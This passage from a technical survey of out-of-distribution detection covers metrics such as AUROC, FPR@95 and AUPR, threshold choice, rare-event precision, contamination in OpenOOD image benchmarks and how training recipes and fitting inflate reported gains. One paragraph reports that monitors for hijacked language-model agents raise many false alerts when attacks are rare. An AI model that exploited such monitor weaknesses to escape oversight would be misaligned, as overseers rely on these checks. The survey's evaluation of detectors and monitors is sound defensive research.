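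$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt 2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

Since 95% of ID scores lie below 1.645, FPR@95 is $\Phi(1.645 - d')$. For a threshold that accepts 99% of ID inputs, 2.326 replaces 1.645.

| AUROC | $d'$ | OOD accepted at 95% ID coverage | OOD accepted at 99% ID coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 43% | 70% |
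| 95% | 2.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 98% | 2.90 | 10% | 28% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 5% | 17% |

A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still let half the OOD inputs through if its threshold is set to reject only one ordinary input in a hundred.

Now suppose a new method raises AUROC from 90% to 95%. Its inventors could describe the gain in any of these ways:

| Description | Before and after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
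| Points of AUROC | 90% to 95% | 5 points |
| Relative rise in AUROC | 90% to 95% | 5.6% |
| Relative rise in AUROC above chance | 40 to 45 points | 12.5% |
| Relative rise in OOD inputs caught, at 95% ID coverage | 57% to 75% | 33% |
| Relative fall in FPR@95 | 43% to 25% | 43% |
| Relative fall in the AUROC shortfall from 100% | 10 to 5 points | 50% |
| Points of FPR@95 | 43.3% to 24.8% | 18.6 points |

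All seven figures are correct, but the relative ones are hard to interpret without the starting value, since halving FPR@95 could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

The Gaussian assumption fits some real results well. Given the detectors' AUROCs on CIFAR-100, the formula predicts that ODIN would refuse 44% of the OOD scenes at 95% ID coverage and that Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector would refuse 91%. Both predictions are within two points of the measured shares. Most of the difference between the 13-point gain in AUROC and the 45-point gain in scenes refused therefore comes from the choice of metric. The fit is poor when one distribution is much wider than the other. For the unequal pair described earlier, which has an AUROC of 91%, the formula predicts an FPR@95 of 40%, but the true value is 25%.

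A one-point gain in AUROC also reflects a larger improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 60% to 61% moves the two distributions apart by 0.04 standard deviations and lowers FPR@95 by less than one point. Going from 98% to 99% moves them apart by 0.39 standard deviations and halves FPR@95. Lee and Kang measured how much fitting on the test's own OOD dataset overstates a gain. As they let the fit use more directions, the overstatement in AUROC peaked and then shrank, which they attribute to the ceiling of the AUROC scale rather than to the fit.

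### Where to set the threshold

ID data alone are enough to set a false-alarm rate, by scoring held-out ID inputs and putting the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proves that this kind of calibration controls its detector's false-alarm rate. Calibration on ID data can't set the share of OOD inputs that get through, because that depends on inputs nobody has seen yet. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) point out that the usual 95% threshold can let through between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs on OpenOOD. They have experts label some inputs while the system runs and adjust the threshold accordingly, which held OOD acceptance to 5% or less in their tests.

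The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can also drift. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes. An increase of one percentage point means 99 more false alarms among 9,900 ordinary inputs. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class.

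Another common choice is the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's statistic. In terms of coverage it is

$$J(\lambda) = C_{\text{ID}}(\lambda) - C_{\text{OOD}}(\lambda)$$

This rule gives ID and OOD coverage equal weight, so lowering ID coverage by ten points counts as an improvement if OOD coverage falls by eleven. It sets no minimum for ID coverage, so each method's operating point depends on its own score distributions. If ID and OOD scores follow Gaussians with equal variance, the best threshold is midway between the two means. A detector with an AUROC of 90% then accepts 82% of ID inputs and 18% of OOD inputs, and one with an AUROC of 95% accepts 88% and 12%.

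Comparing OOD coverage alone can mislead, because a stricter threshold lowers it for any detector. The detector with an AUROC of 90% accepts 43% of OOD inputs when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Moving it to the Youden threshold cuts its OOD coverage to 18%, a relative reduction of 58%, though the detector has not changed. It also now refuses 18% of ID inputs, up from 5%. A fair comparison gives every method the same ID coverage, or at least reports ID coverage next to OOD coverage. Barker and colleagues report both, and for one pair of datasets ID coverage ranges from 92% to 97% across the methods they compare.

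Another problem with Youden's rule is that it requires OOD data. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a comparison of detectors of AI-written text, describes a Youden threshold tuned on the test domain as an oracle ceiling and a threshold fixed on ID validation data as the realistic option. The choice of threshold mattered for one detector, whose AUROC on texts from a new source was 99.5% even though its F1 scores at the default threshold of 0.5 suggested much worse performance. Its ranking of the texts was excellent, but the default threshold was in the wrong place. A second detector had an AUROC of only 80.6%, so no threshold would have made it perform well.

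### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of ID and OOD inputs, but a deployed system may meet an unfamiliar one only occasionally. Take 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD, and a detector with an FPR@95 of 20%. It catches 80 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also refuses 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms. Of its 575 alarms, 14% are right. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on detectors of AI-generated images, gives the general formula, where $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate:

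$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Better detection barely helps at this threshold. Halving FPR@95 to 10% raises precision from 14% to 15%, and a perfect detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would still be right in only 17% of its alarms, because the threshold itself guarantees 495 false ones. The operator has to raise the threshold and accept more misses. If the scores are equal Gaussians, the choices for this detector are as follows:

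| ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 99% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 99.9% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

Real detectors show the same pattern. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, an ensemble had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with only 13% of the ensemble's. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that monitor language-model agents for signs of hijacking. One with an AUROC of 87.9% raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks occurred in 2% of runs and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them. If attacks occurred in 0.1% of runs, only one alert in 250 would be true. Precision also depended on which harmless runs the test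 included, because several detectors flagged deliberately difficult ones far more often than plain ones.

AUPR depends on how rare OOD inputs are in the test set. If ID and OOD scores follow Gaussians with equal variance and the AUROC is 95%, the AUPR is about 95% when half the test inputs are OOD, 77% when a tenth are and 40% when a hundredth are. Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet classifiers on 45,000 ID images, with either 49,000 OOD images from SSB-hard or 5,879 from NINCO. A detector with an AUROC of 95% on both would have an AUPR of about 95% on SSB-hard and 79% on NINCO. An AUPR gain therefore means little unless the paper states the mix of ID and OOD inputs, and it does not carry over to a system with a different mix.

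*What Information Matters?* and *GOLD* both warn that AUROC can be too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and offer AUPR as the more realistic measure. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general form of this advice. They compare the two metrics by writing both as averages over the scores $t$ of the positive inputs, here the OOD ones. With $f(t)$ for the share of ID inputs scoring above $t$ and $a(t)$ for the share of all inputs scoring above $t$,

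$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[f(t)], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{a(t)}\right]$$

Apart from the fixed factor $1-\pi$, AUPR differs from AUROC in dividing by $a(t)$, which gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the list, where the detector raises few alarms. Swapping an ID input with an OOD input ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPR more near the top. The right metric therefore depends on how people will use the alarms. An inspector who has time to check only the twenty most suspect images should care most about mistakes near the top. If missing an OOD input would do serious harm, mistakes lower down matter more, however rare OOD inputs are. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of the claim that AUPR is better when classes are imbalanced, and found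 that authors often make the claim without a citation or cite works that do not argue for it.

### Averages, repeated runs and "up to"

Published tables usually average a metric over several OOD datasets. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give one AUROC for the near-OOD group and one for the far-OOD group. Averaging can hide a loss on one dataset, and the choice of metric can determine whether the average shows a gain. Suppose an old detector has an AUROC of 90% on each of two datasets, and a new one has 99% on the first and 81% on the second. The average AUROC stays at 90%. Under the Gaussian conversion, average FPR@95 improves from 43% to 35%, even though the new detector accepts 66% of the OOD inputs from the second dataset.

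Relative changes also let one result yield several percentages. Suppose FPR@95 falls from 2% to 1% on one dataset and from 60% to 54% on another. A paper could report that the method reduces errors by "up to 50%", by 30% if it averages the two relative reductions, or by 11% if it averages the error rates first (from 31% to 27.5%). The 50% figure comes from the dataset where the detector caught one more OOD input in a hundred, compared with six more on the other. Barker and colleagues' "up to" figures are also maxima, taken over a range of datasets, attacks and uncertainty measures.

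Chance also inflates the largest gain among several comparisons. If a paper made twenty independent comparisons with no real difference in any of them, and each measured difference varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest apparent gain would average about 3.7 points.

Some of that chance comes from training, since the same recipe gives a slightly different network with each random seed. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector has a mean AUROC of 84.2% over three training runs, and ODIN has 82.9%. The standard deviations are 2.4 and 1.9 points, so the 1.3-point lead is weak evidence that Lee and colleagues' detector is better. The 1.8-point gap between maximum softmax probability, at 88.0%, and a modified version of Lee and colleagues' distance, at 89.8%, is far more convincing because both standard deviations are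 below 0.3 points. All these scores come from the same three classifiers, so the gap between two methods on each classifier would be a sharper test than their separate standard deviations. For ImageNet-1K, the full thousand-class version, the table gives one figure per method and no standard deviation.

### Criticisms of AUROC and proposed replacements

AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that no operator would choose, such as a threshold that refuses half of all ordinary inputs. It also ignores how far apart the scores are. If every ID input scored 0.50 and every OOD input scored 0.51, AUROC would be 100%, although a tiny shift in the scores could undo the separation. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, takes up a metric that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues designed for this problem, the area under the threshold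 curve (AUTC). After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, one measures the area under the false-alarm rate and the area under the miss rate as the threshold moves across that range, and averages the two. The result simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar S_{\text{OOD}} - \bar S_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

where $\bar S$ is an average score and lower is better. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 give 0.495, hardly better than the 0.5 of a useless detector, while 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.1. The drawback is that AUTC depends on the scale. Taking the logarithm of every score changes no decision, provided the threshold changes with it, but it does change AUTC. One extreme score can also squeeze all the others together when they are rescaled. That makes AUTC awkward for comparing vacuity, energy and distances, which have no common scale.

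In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) object that AUROC doesn't measure the classifier's errors on familiar inputs. They trained two CIFAR-100 classifiers, one ordinarily and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix gave the better AUROC on handwritten digits, but its confidence predicted mistakes on CIFAR-100 itself less well. They propose replacing AUROC with DS-F1, which sets one threshold on a score for unfamiliarity and another on a score for likely error. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are both ID and correctly classified, recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and DS-F1 is the highest harmonic mean of the two over all pairs of thresholds. DS-F1 ranks the ordinary classifier higher. It is closer to what an operator wants, but its thresholds are chosen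 using the test labels, as in Youden's rule, and because it includes precision, it changes with the mix of ID and OOD inputs.

Other critics doubt that separating two datasets is the right task. In object detection, where a program must also locate each object in a picture, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR@95 don't count unknown objects that the program misses entirely, and recommends metrics that do. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the score that maximises AUROC is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which doesn't depend on the classifier's errors. They compared fourteen uncertainty methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate the avoidable error in each prediction. Ranking the methods by OOD detection gave a very different order from ranking them by how well they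 identified that error. AUROC can also understate a detector's usefulness. *MOOD* (2026), which studied predictions of the properties of materials, found that refusing the most suspect inputs typically reduced error even where AUROC was near chance.

There is still a good case for using a threshold-free metric to compare methods in general, which McDermott and colleagues distinguish from choosing a method for a known use. In a general comparison, nobody knows the threshold or the relative harm of misses and false alarms, so there is no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another, and AUROC weights them all equally. AUROC is also unaffected by the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test set and the scale of the scores. These advantages disappear for a known use, because the operator has a tolerable false-alarm rate and some idea of how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. Given each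 dataset's OOD coverage at 95% and 99% ID coverage, the operator could work out how many alarms to expect and how many would be right, which AUROC alone does not allow.

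## The standard image benchmarks and what their results show

Researchers build an OOD detection benchmark by training a classifier on an ID dataset and collecting other datasets whose classes it never learned. They remove any images in those datasets that show ID classes, score the rest with each detector and compute the metrics. They use the same classifier for all post-hoc detectors but train a separate one for each method that has its own training loss.

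In the CIFAR-10 suite of OpenOOD v1.5, for example, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the 50,000 training images. They kept 9,000 of the 10,000 test images for testing and used the other 1,000 for tuning. They removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR from Tiny ImageNet, an OOD dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, and set aside 20 of its classes for tuning. They also removed 1,305 images from Places365, a collection of scenes.

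### From single pairs to OpenOOD

Early tests usually paired one ID dataset with one OOD dataset. Researchers might train a classifier on MNIST digits and test it on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), or train one on CIFAR-10 and test it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They still test evidential methods on such pairs, as in the 2026 comparison of vacuity with a new margin measure, which used CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

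Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in content, background and style, so a detector can separate the two by responding to any of these. Zhang and colleagues left out two other OOD datasets, the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet used in the ODIN paper, because the images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

Other researchers split a single dataset, for example training on six of CIFAR-10's classes and using the other four as OOD data. Sensoy and colleagues used this kind of split in their first test of EDL. Splitting removes most differences in image style, but it leaves very few classes. OpenOOD v1.5 avoids removing classes by using CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD dataset for CIFAR-10. Their images look alike because both datasets come from the same larger collection.

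The first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, put many detectors through one common test, but mostly on small datasets and with a single training run per method. Some classes in the OOD data it supplied for training also appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification for methods that used those data. Version 1.5 keeps the two sets of classes apart, adds larger suites and uses three training runs everywhere except on ImageNet-1K. It has four standard suites:

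| ID dataset | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (9,000 test images) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 (9,000 test images) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K (45,000 test images) | SSB-hard (49,000), NINCO (5,879) | iNaturalist (10,000), Textures (5,640 in the full collection), OpenImage-O (15,869) |

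ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, so experiments on it take less computation. SSB-hard covers 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The iNaturalist images show plants, Textures has close-ups of patterns such as stripes, and OpenImage-O comes from a general photo collection.

For the CIFAR suites, Zhang and colleagues chose the near-OOD datasets by their content. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they put the datasets on which detectors performed worst in the near-OOD group. On ImageNet, "near-OOD" therefore means only "hard for existing detectors". On CIFAR-100, where the grouping is based on content, maximum softmax probability does better on the near-OOD group (AUROC 80.3%) than on the far-OOD group (77.8%).

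### Familiar objects in the OOD images

An OOD dataset can be hard because many of its images are actually in-distribution (ID). Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of twelve OOD datasets used with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if any object from the thousand classes was visible in it, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

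| Dataset | Images containing an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from classes that should never have been in the dataset. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has one for hay. Other images come from new classes but happen to include a familiar object, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. Whether these are mistakes depends on how OOD is defined, since a photograph of an unknown animal with oranges behind it is OOD if only the main subject counts. The percentages combine both kinds.

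Some test images labelled out-of-distribution contain familiar objects, so a benchmark can count it as an error when a detector correctly accepts them. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, recognised the pole with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which the benchmark counted as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, so the detector rejected the image, and the benchmark counted that as correct.

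The effect on AUROC can be large. Suppose a share $c$ of the "OOD" images contain ID objects, and a detector scores those exactly like ordinary ID images while ranking every truly unfamiliar image above them. Its AUROC would be

$$(1-c)\cdot 100\% + c \cdot 50\%$$

For SSB-hard, with $c = 0.416$, the ceiling is 79%. Differences between detectors also shrink, because only 58% of the images are useful for comparing them. A true lead of 5 points would appear as 2.9. Because $c$ was estimated from 400 images, it is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and the ceiling by about 2.5 points.

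Real detectors can exceed such a ceiling, because an image may look odd even if it contains a familiar object, and the benchmark counts rejecting that image as correct. The same calculation puts the ceiling at about 95% for the far-OOD group on ImageNet-1K, and the best result in OpenOOD v1.5 is 96.1%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two detectors on a vision transformer before and after removing images that contain ID objects from the OOD datasets. On Species, the removal lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it lowered FPR@95 by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The gap between the detectors widened by about 7 points in both cases. This shows that ID objects in the test images can hide much of a real difference between detectors, but not that they reversed the ranking here. A reversal is possible in principle. If one detector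 has an AUROC of 90% on the clean images of SSB-hard and 60% on the rest, and another has 92% and 50%, their AUROCs on the full dataset are 77.5% and 74.5%, so the detector that is better on clean images scores three points lower.

To avoid this problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes and inspected every image themselves, with a network's top five predictions displayed to remind them of the thousand ID classes. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because it fits one reading of the ImageNet class "orangutan", but kept the northern elephant seal because it lacks the external ears of the ImageNet class "sea lion". They did not choose the classes at random, so average performance on NINCO does not estimate performance on unfamiliar images in general. Even with ID objects excluded, many of the eleven detectors they tested did not consistently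 outperform maximum softmax probability.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked dataset, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO and the two cleanest datasets in the table above, but its near-OOD average on ImageNet weights SSB-hard and NINCO equally. By the earlier calculation, a detector that was perfect on NINCO and treated familiar objects as familiar would have a near-OOD average of about 90%.

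### No method wins everywhere

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in per cent, for some of the methods in OpenOOD v1.5, including every method with the highest score in a column.

| Method | What it does | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Baseline | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Temperature scaling | Divides the logits by a constant before softmax | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
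| Energy | Uses the overall level of the logits | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| KNN | Measures the distance to nearby training images | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | Removes small features and rescales the rest | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| RotPred | Also trains the network to recognise rotation | 92.7 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 92.6 | 76.5 / 90.0 |
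| LogitNorm | Scales the logits to a fixed length in training | 92.3 / 96.7 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 74.6 / 91.5 |
| NPOS | Trains on artificial outliers | 89.8 / 94.1 | 78.4 / 82.3 | 79.4 / 94.5 | – |
| Outlier exposure | Trains on real OOD images | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | – |

The best results in the eight columns come from five methods. ASH has the best result on ImageNet-1K for both groups but is 12 to 13 points below the baseline on CIFAR-10. KNN has the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 but is almost 5 points below the baseline on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no single winner.

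Only temperature scaling beats the baseline in all eight columns of the full results, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. ASH improves far-OOD detection by 10.5 points on ImageNet-1K but fails on CIFAR-10, so a paper that tested it on only one of these datasets could report either a large gain or a failure, depending on which it used.

Most of the progress has been on far-OOD images. Of the 18 other post-hoc methods with results on ImageNet-1K, 14 beat the baseline on the far-OOD group and only 6 on the near-OOD group. The largest near-OOD improvement over the baseline is 2.2 points. Under the Gaussian conversion, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would then accept about 71% of near-OOD images instead of 74%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers designed their methods mainly with far-OOD datasets in mind. The familiar objects in SSB-hard would also limit near-OOD results.

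Methods that change how the classifier is trained do well on CIFAR-10, where RotPred and LogitNorm beat the best post-hoc scores by about 2 points on the near-OOD group and 3 on the far-OOD group. These methods have no general advantage on the ImageNet suites. Outlier exposure has a large lead on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, but this lead depends on its OOD training images, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two test datasets. Those training images don't resemble the far-OOD group, and several methods that use no OOD training images beat outlier exposure there.

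Special training for OOD detection can also lower the classifier's accuracy on ID images, which AUROC does not measure. The drop is less than one percentage point for most methods, but CSI cut accuracy from 77.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100, and UDG cut it from 86.4% to 68.1% on ImageNet-200.

The main results don't include evidential networks, Prior Networks, Posterior Networks, deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. Readers therefore can't use them to see how an evidential method with a reported gain on CIFAR-10 and SVHN would rank among the methods that were tested. SVHN is one of four datasets in the far-OOD group for CIFAR-10, and simple changes to the training already bring that group's average to almost 97%.

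### A different classifier can change the order

Each of these suites holds the classifier fixed, which makes the comparison fair but makes the ranking depend on that classifier. Zhang and colleagues tried two vision transformers on ImageNet-1K. Both were about 5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 but had no clear advantage at detection. ASH and ReAct, which clips unusually large features, were the two best post-hoc methods on the ResNet-50 but did much worse on the transformers. RMDS, a modified Mahalanobis distance, did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50. Most post-hoc methods come from work on convolutional networks such as ResNets, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these methods don't suit transformers.

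The architecture can stay the same and the results still change. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, collected 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different recipes. A recipe covers such things as the loss, the length of training and the ways of altering training images. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, using the five OOD datasets of OpenOOD's ImageNet suite, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of synthetic images. Averaged over all detectors and datasets, the results for some of the recipes were:

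| Training recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, which mixes altered copies of an image | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| timm A2, a recipe for high accuracy | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2, a recipe for high accuracy | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The most accurate network in the study, TorchVision 2, is almost 15 points worse at detection than the ordinary network. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the network's features and narrow the range of its largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. But the effect depends on the test data. In the comparison by Li, Sha and colleagues described earlier, CutMix improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on handwritten digits.

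Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers are better at detection. Krumpl and colleagues saw this only among networks no more accurate than ordinary training produces, where the rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.38. Most of those networks had been trained on adversarial examples, which lowers accuracy. Among more accurate networks the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to predict anything about a particular network. A lab therefore can't count on improving its detector just by training a more accurate classifier.

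They also found that the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. Another 21% came from the pairing of network and detector, because certain detectors did unusually well or badly on certain networks. This was far more than either the network or the detector explained alone. When they left out the near-OOD datasets, on which all detectors perform poorly, the share due to the pairing rose to 33%.

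ASH, ReAct and the related method SCALE gave their best or nearly their best results on the ordinary network, which researchers usually use to develop and test such methods. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks. Gram, a 2020 method based on correlations between features in many layers, was much steadier and lost an average of 1.7 points relative to the ordinary network.

Gram ranks surprisingly high in this study, given that it is one of the worst methods on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5, with 61.7% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD ones. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which they say follows the original more closely. Their extra datasets may explain part of the change, but a method's rank in a benchmark can evidently also depend on how it is implemented.

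Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the architecture and the training together. They tested 22 scores on a vision transformer and on VGG-13, an older convolutional network that they trained with three versions of the loss. The study used four ID datasets and five random seeds. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by measuring distances with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, rather than judging by eye. SVHN fell in the middle group for the CIFAR datasets and in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

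On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit did best on the near group, while scores based on feature geometry did best on more distant data. On the transformer, most of the best scores measured how badly a compressed description of the training features reproduces the new image's features. On both networks, simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at telling correct answers from wrong ones on ID images.

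Beating a direct predecessor was a poor guide to how well a score did against all the others. On VGG-13, Mahalanobis++ improved on plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons but was rarely among the best scores. But in additional tests on ImageNet, it was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of comparisons.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that these changes follow from the shape of the learned features, such as how tightly each class clusters, and can therefore be predicted. Using the VGG-13 networks, they fitted a predictor that selects a shortlist of scores from eight such measurements, then tested it on ResNet-18 networks. They measured regret, the gap in performance between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. Compared with using the best single score everywhere, the predictor cut average regret by 55% on the near group, 75% on the middle group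 and 80% on the far group.

Much of this reduction comes from comparing a list with a single score. The shortlists held about eight scores, and regret is calculated from only the best one, which an operator could not identify without OOD data. Random lists of the same length would have cut regret by 30%, 61% and 44%. The predictor clearly beat the random lists on these networks, so the feature measurements are informative. But on 47 ImageNet networks and on the transformers, it did about as well as random lists.

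### How large a gain must be

The training recipes in Krumpl and colleagues' study can help judge the size of a gain from a method that needs its own training, such as EDL. Of the 22 recipes that differ mainly in how they alter the training images, 18 have average AUROCs within 3.3 points of each other. A new method's lead of less than about 3 points could therefore come from a training change unrelated to uncertainty.

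The choice of baseline can produce a larger gap. Classifiers trained with any of the ten recipes designed for high accuracy detect worse than those with ordinary training, by 7 points on average. A new method compared with one of these classifiers could lead by 7 points because its own classifier had ordinary training. Across the 41 recipes that leave out adversarial training, results vary by 15 points, so a smaller gain could come from the choice of recipe alone. These figures are averages over 21 detectors, and a single detector may vary more. Researchers can separate the effect of the training from that of the score by also computing the old score, such as maximum softmax probability, on the newly trained network. If the old score improves by as much as the new method does, the gain comes from the training.

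A post-hoc score doesn't have this problem, because it shares a classifier with its rivals. Even a one-point lead can be real on that classifier if it holds up over repeated training runs. What remains uncertain is whether the lead carries over to other classifiers. Zhang and colleagues' results with different recipes allow a direct check for ASH, whose near-OOD lead over maximum softmax probability was:

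| Training recipe | Lead on ImageNet-1K | Lead on ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +2.2 points | −1.0 points |
| StyleAugment | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| RandAugment | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| AugMix | +4.7 | −0.6 |
| DeepAugment | +2.5 | −0.8 |
| PixMix | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| RegMixup | +1.4 | −4.8 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH leads with every recipe, but the size of its lead varies more than threefold. On ImageNet-200, it trails with every recipe, although the OOD images are the same and the ID classes are a subset of ImageNet-1K's. The ImageNet-200 classifier is a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50, so the smaller network or the smaller number of classes could be responsible. For a post-hoc score, a 2-point lead that holds over several networks and ID datasets is better evidence than a 10-point lead on one network and dataset.

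## How fitting on OOD data inflates a gain

Most detectors have settings that researchers must choose after training the classifier. ASH needs a share of features to remove, ODIN needs a constant to divide the logits by, and any detector that makes decisions needs a threshold. Researchers usually choose these settings by trying the detector on some OOD images, so the result depends on how closely those images resemble the test images. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers in several earlier papers, including those on ODIN and Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector, chose the settings using the test images themselves.

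### Where OOD data enter a detector

The most limited way to fit on OOD images is to use them to choose one constant. Using them to set the threshold also fits only one number, which affects the reported coverage and accuracy but not the AUROC.

A combiner has more parameters to fit. Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector uses a regression on ID and OOD images to weight the distance in each layer, with separate weights for each OOD dataset. Other combiners merge many scores or take the whole feature vector as input. Outlier exposure goes further and trains the classifier itself on stand-in OOD images.

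OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside OOD images for choosing constants, drawn from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR suites and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet suites. The test doesn't reuse these images, but it does include others from the same two collections.

Researchers commonly test a fitted detector on unseen images from the same OOD dataset. This test can reveal that the detector has memorised individual images, but not that it has learned to recognise the dataset, for example by its typical subjects, because the unseen images share those subjects.

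### The within and hold-out protocols

Lee and Kang measured how much of a reported gain comes from recognising the dataset. They split the ID evaluation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted each detector in two ways:

- In the within protocol, the fit uses $A$ and $t_a$.
- In the hold-out protocol, the fit uses $A$ and the corresponding halves of all the other OOD datasets.

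Both protocols test on $B$ and $t_b$, so only the OOD images used for fitting differ. If $w(t)$ and $h(t)$ are the two AUROCs, the inflation is their average difference over the set $T$ of OOD datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big)$$

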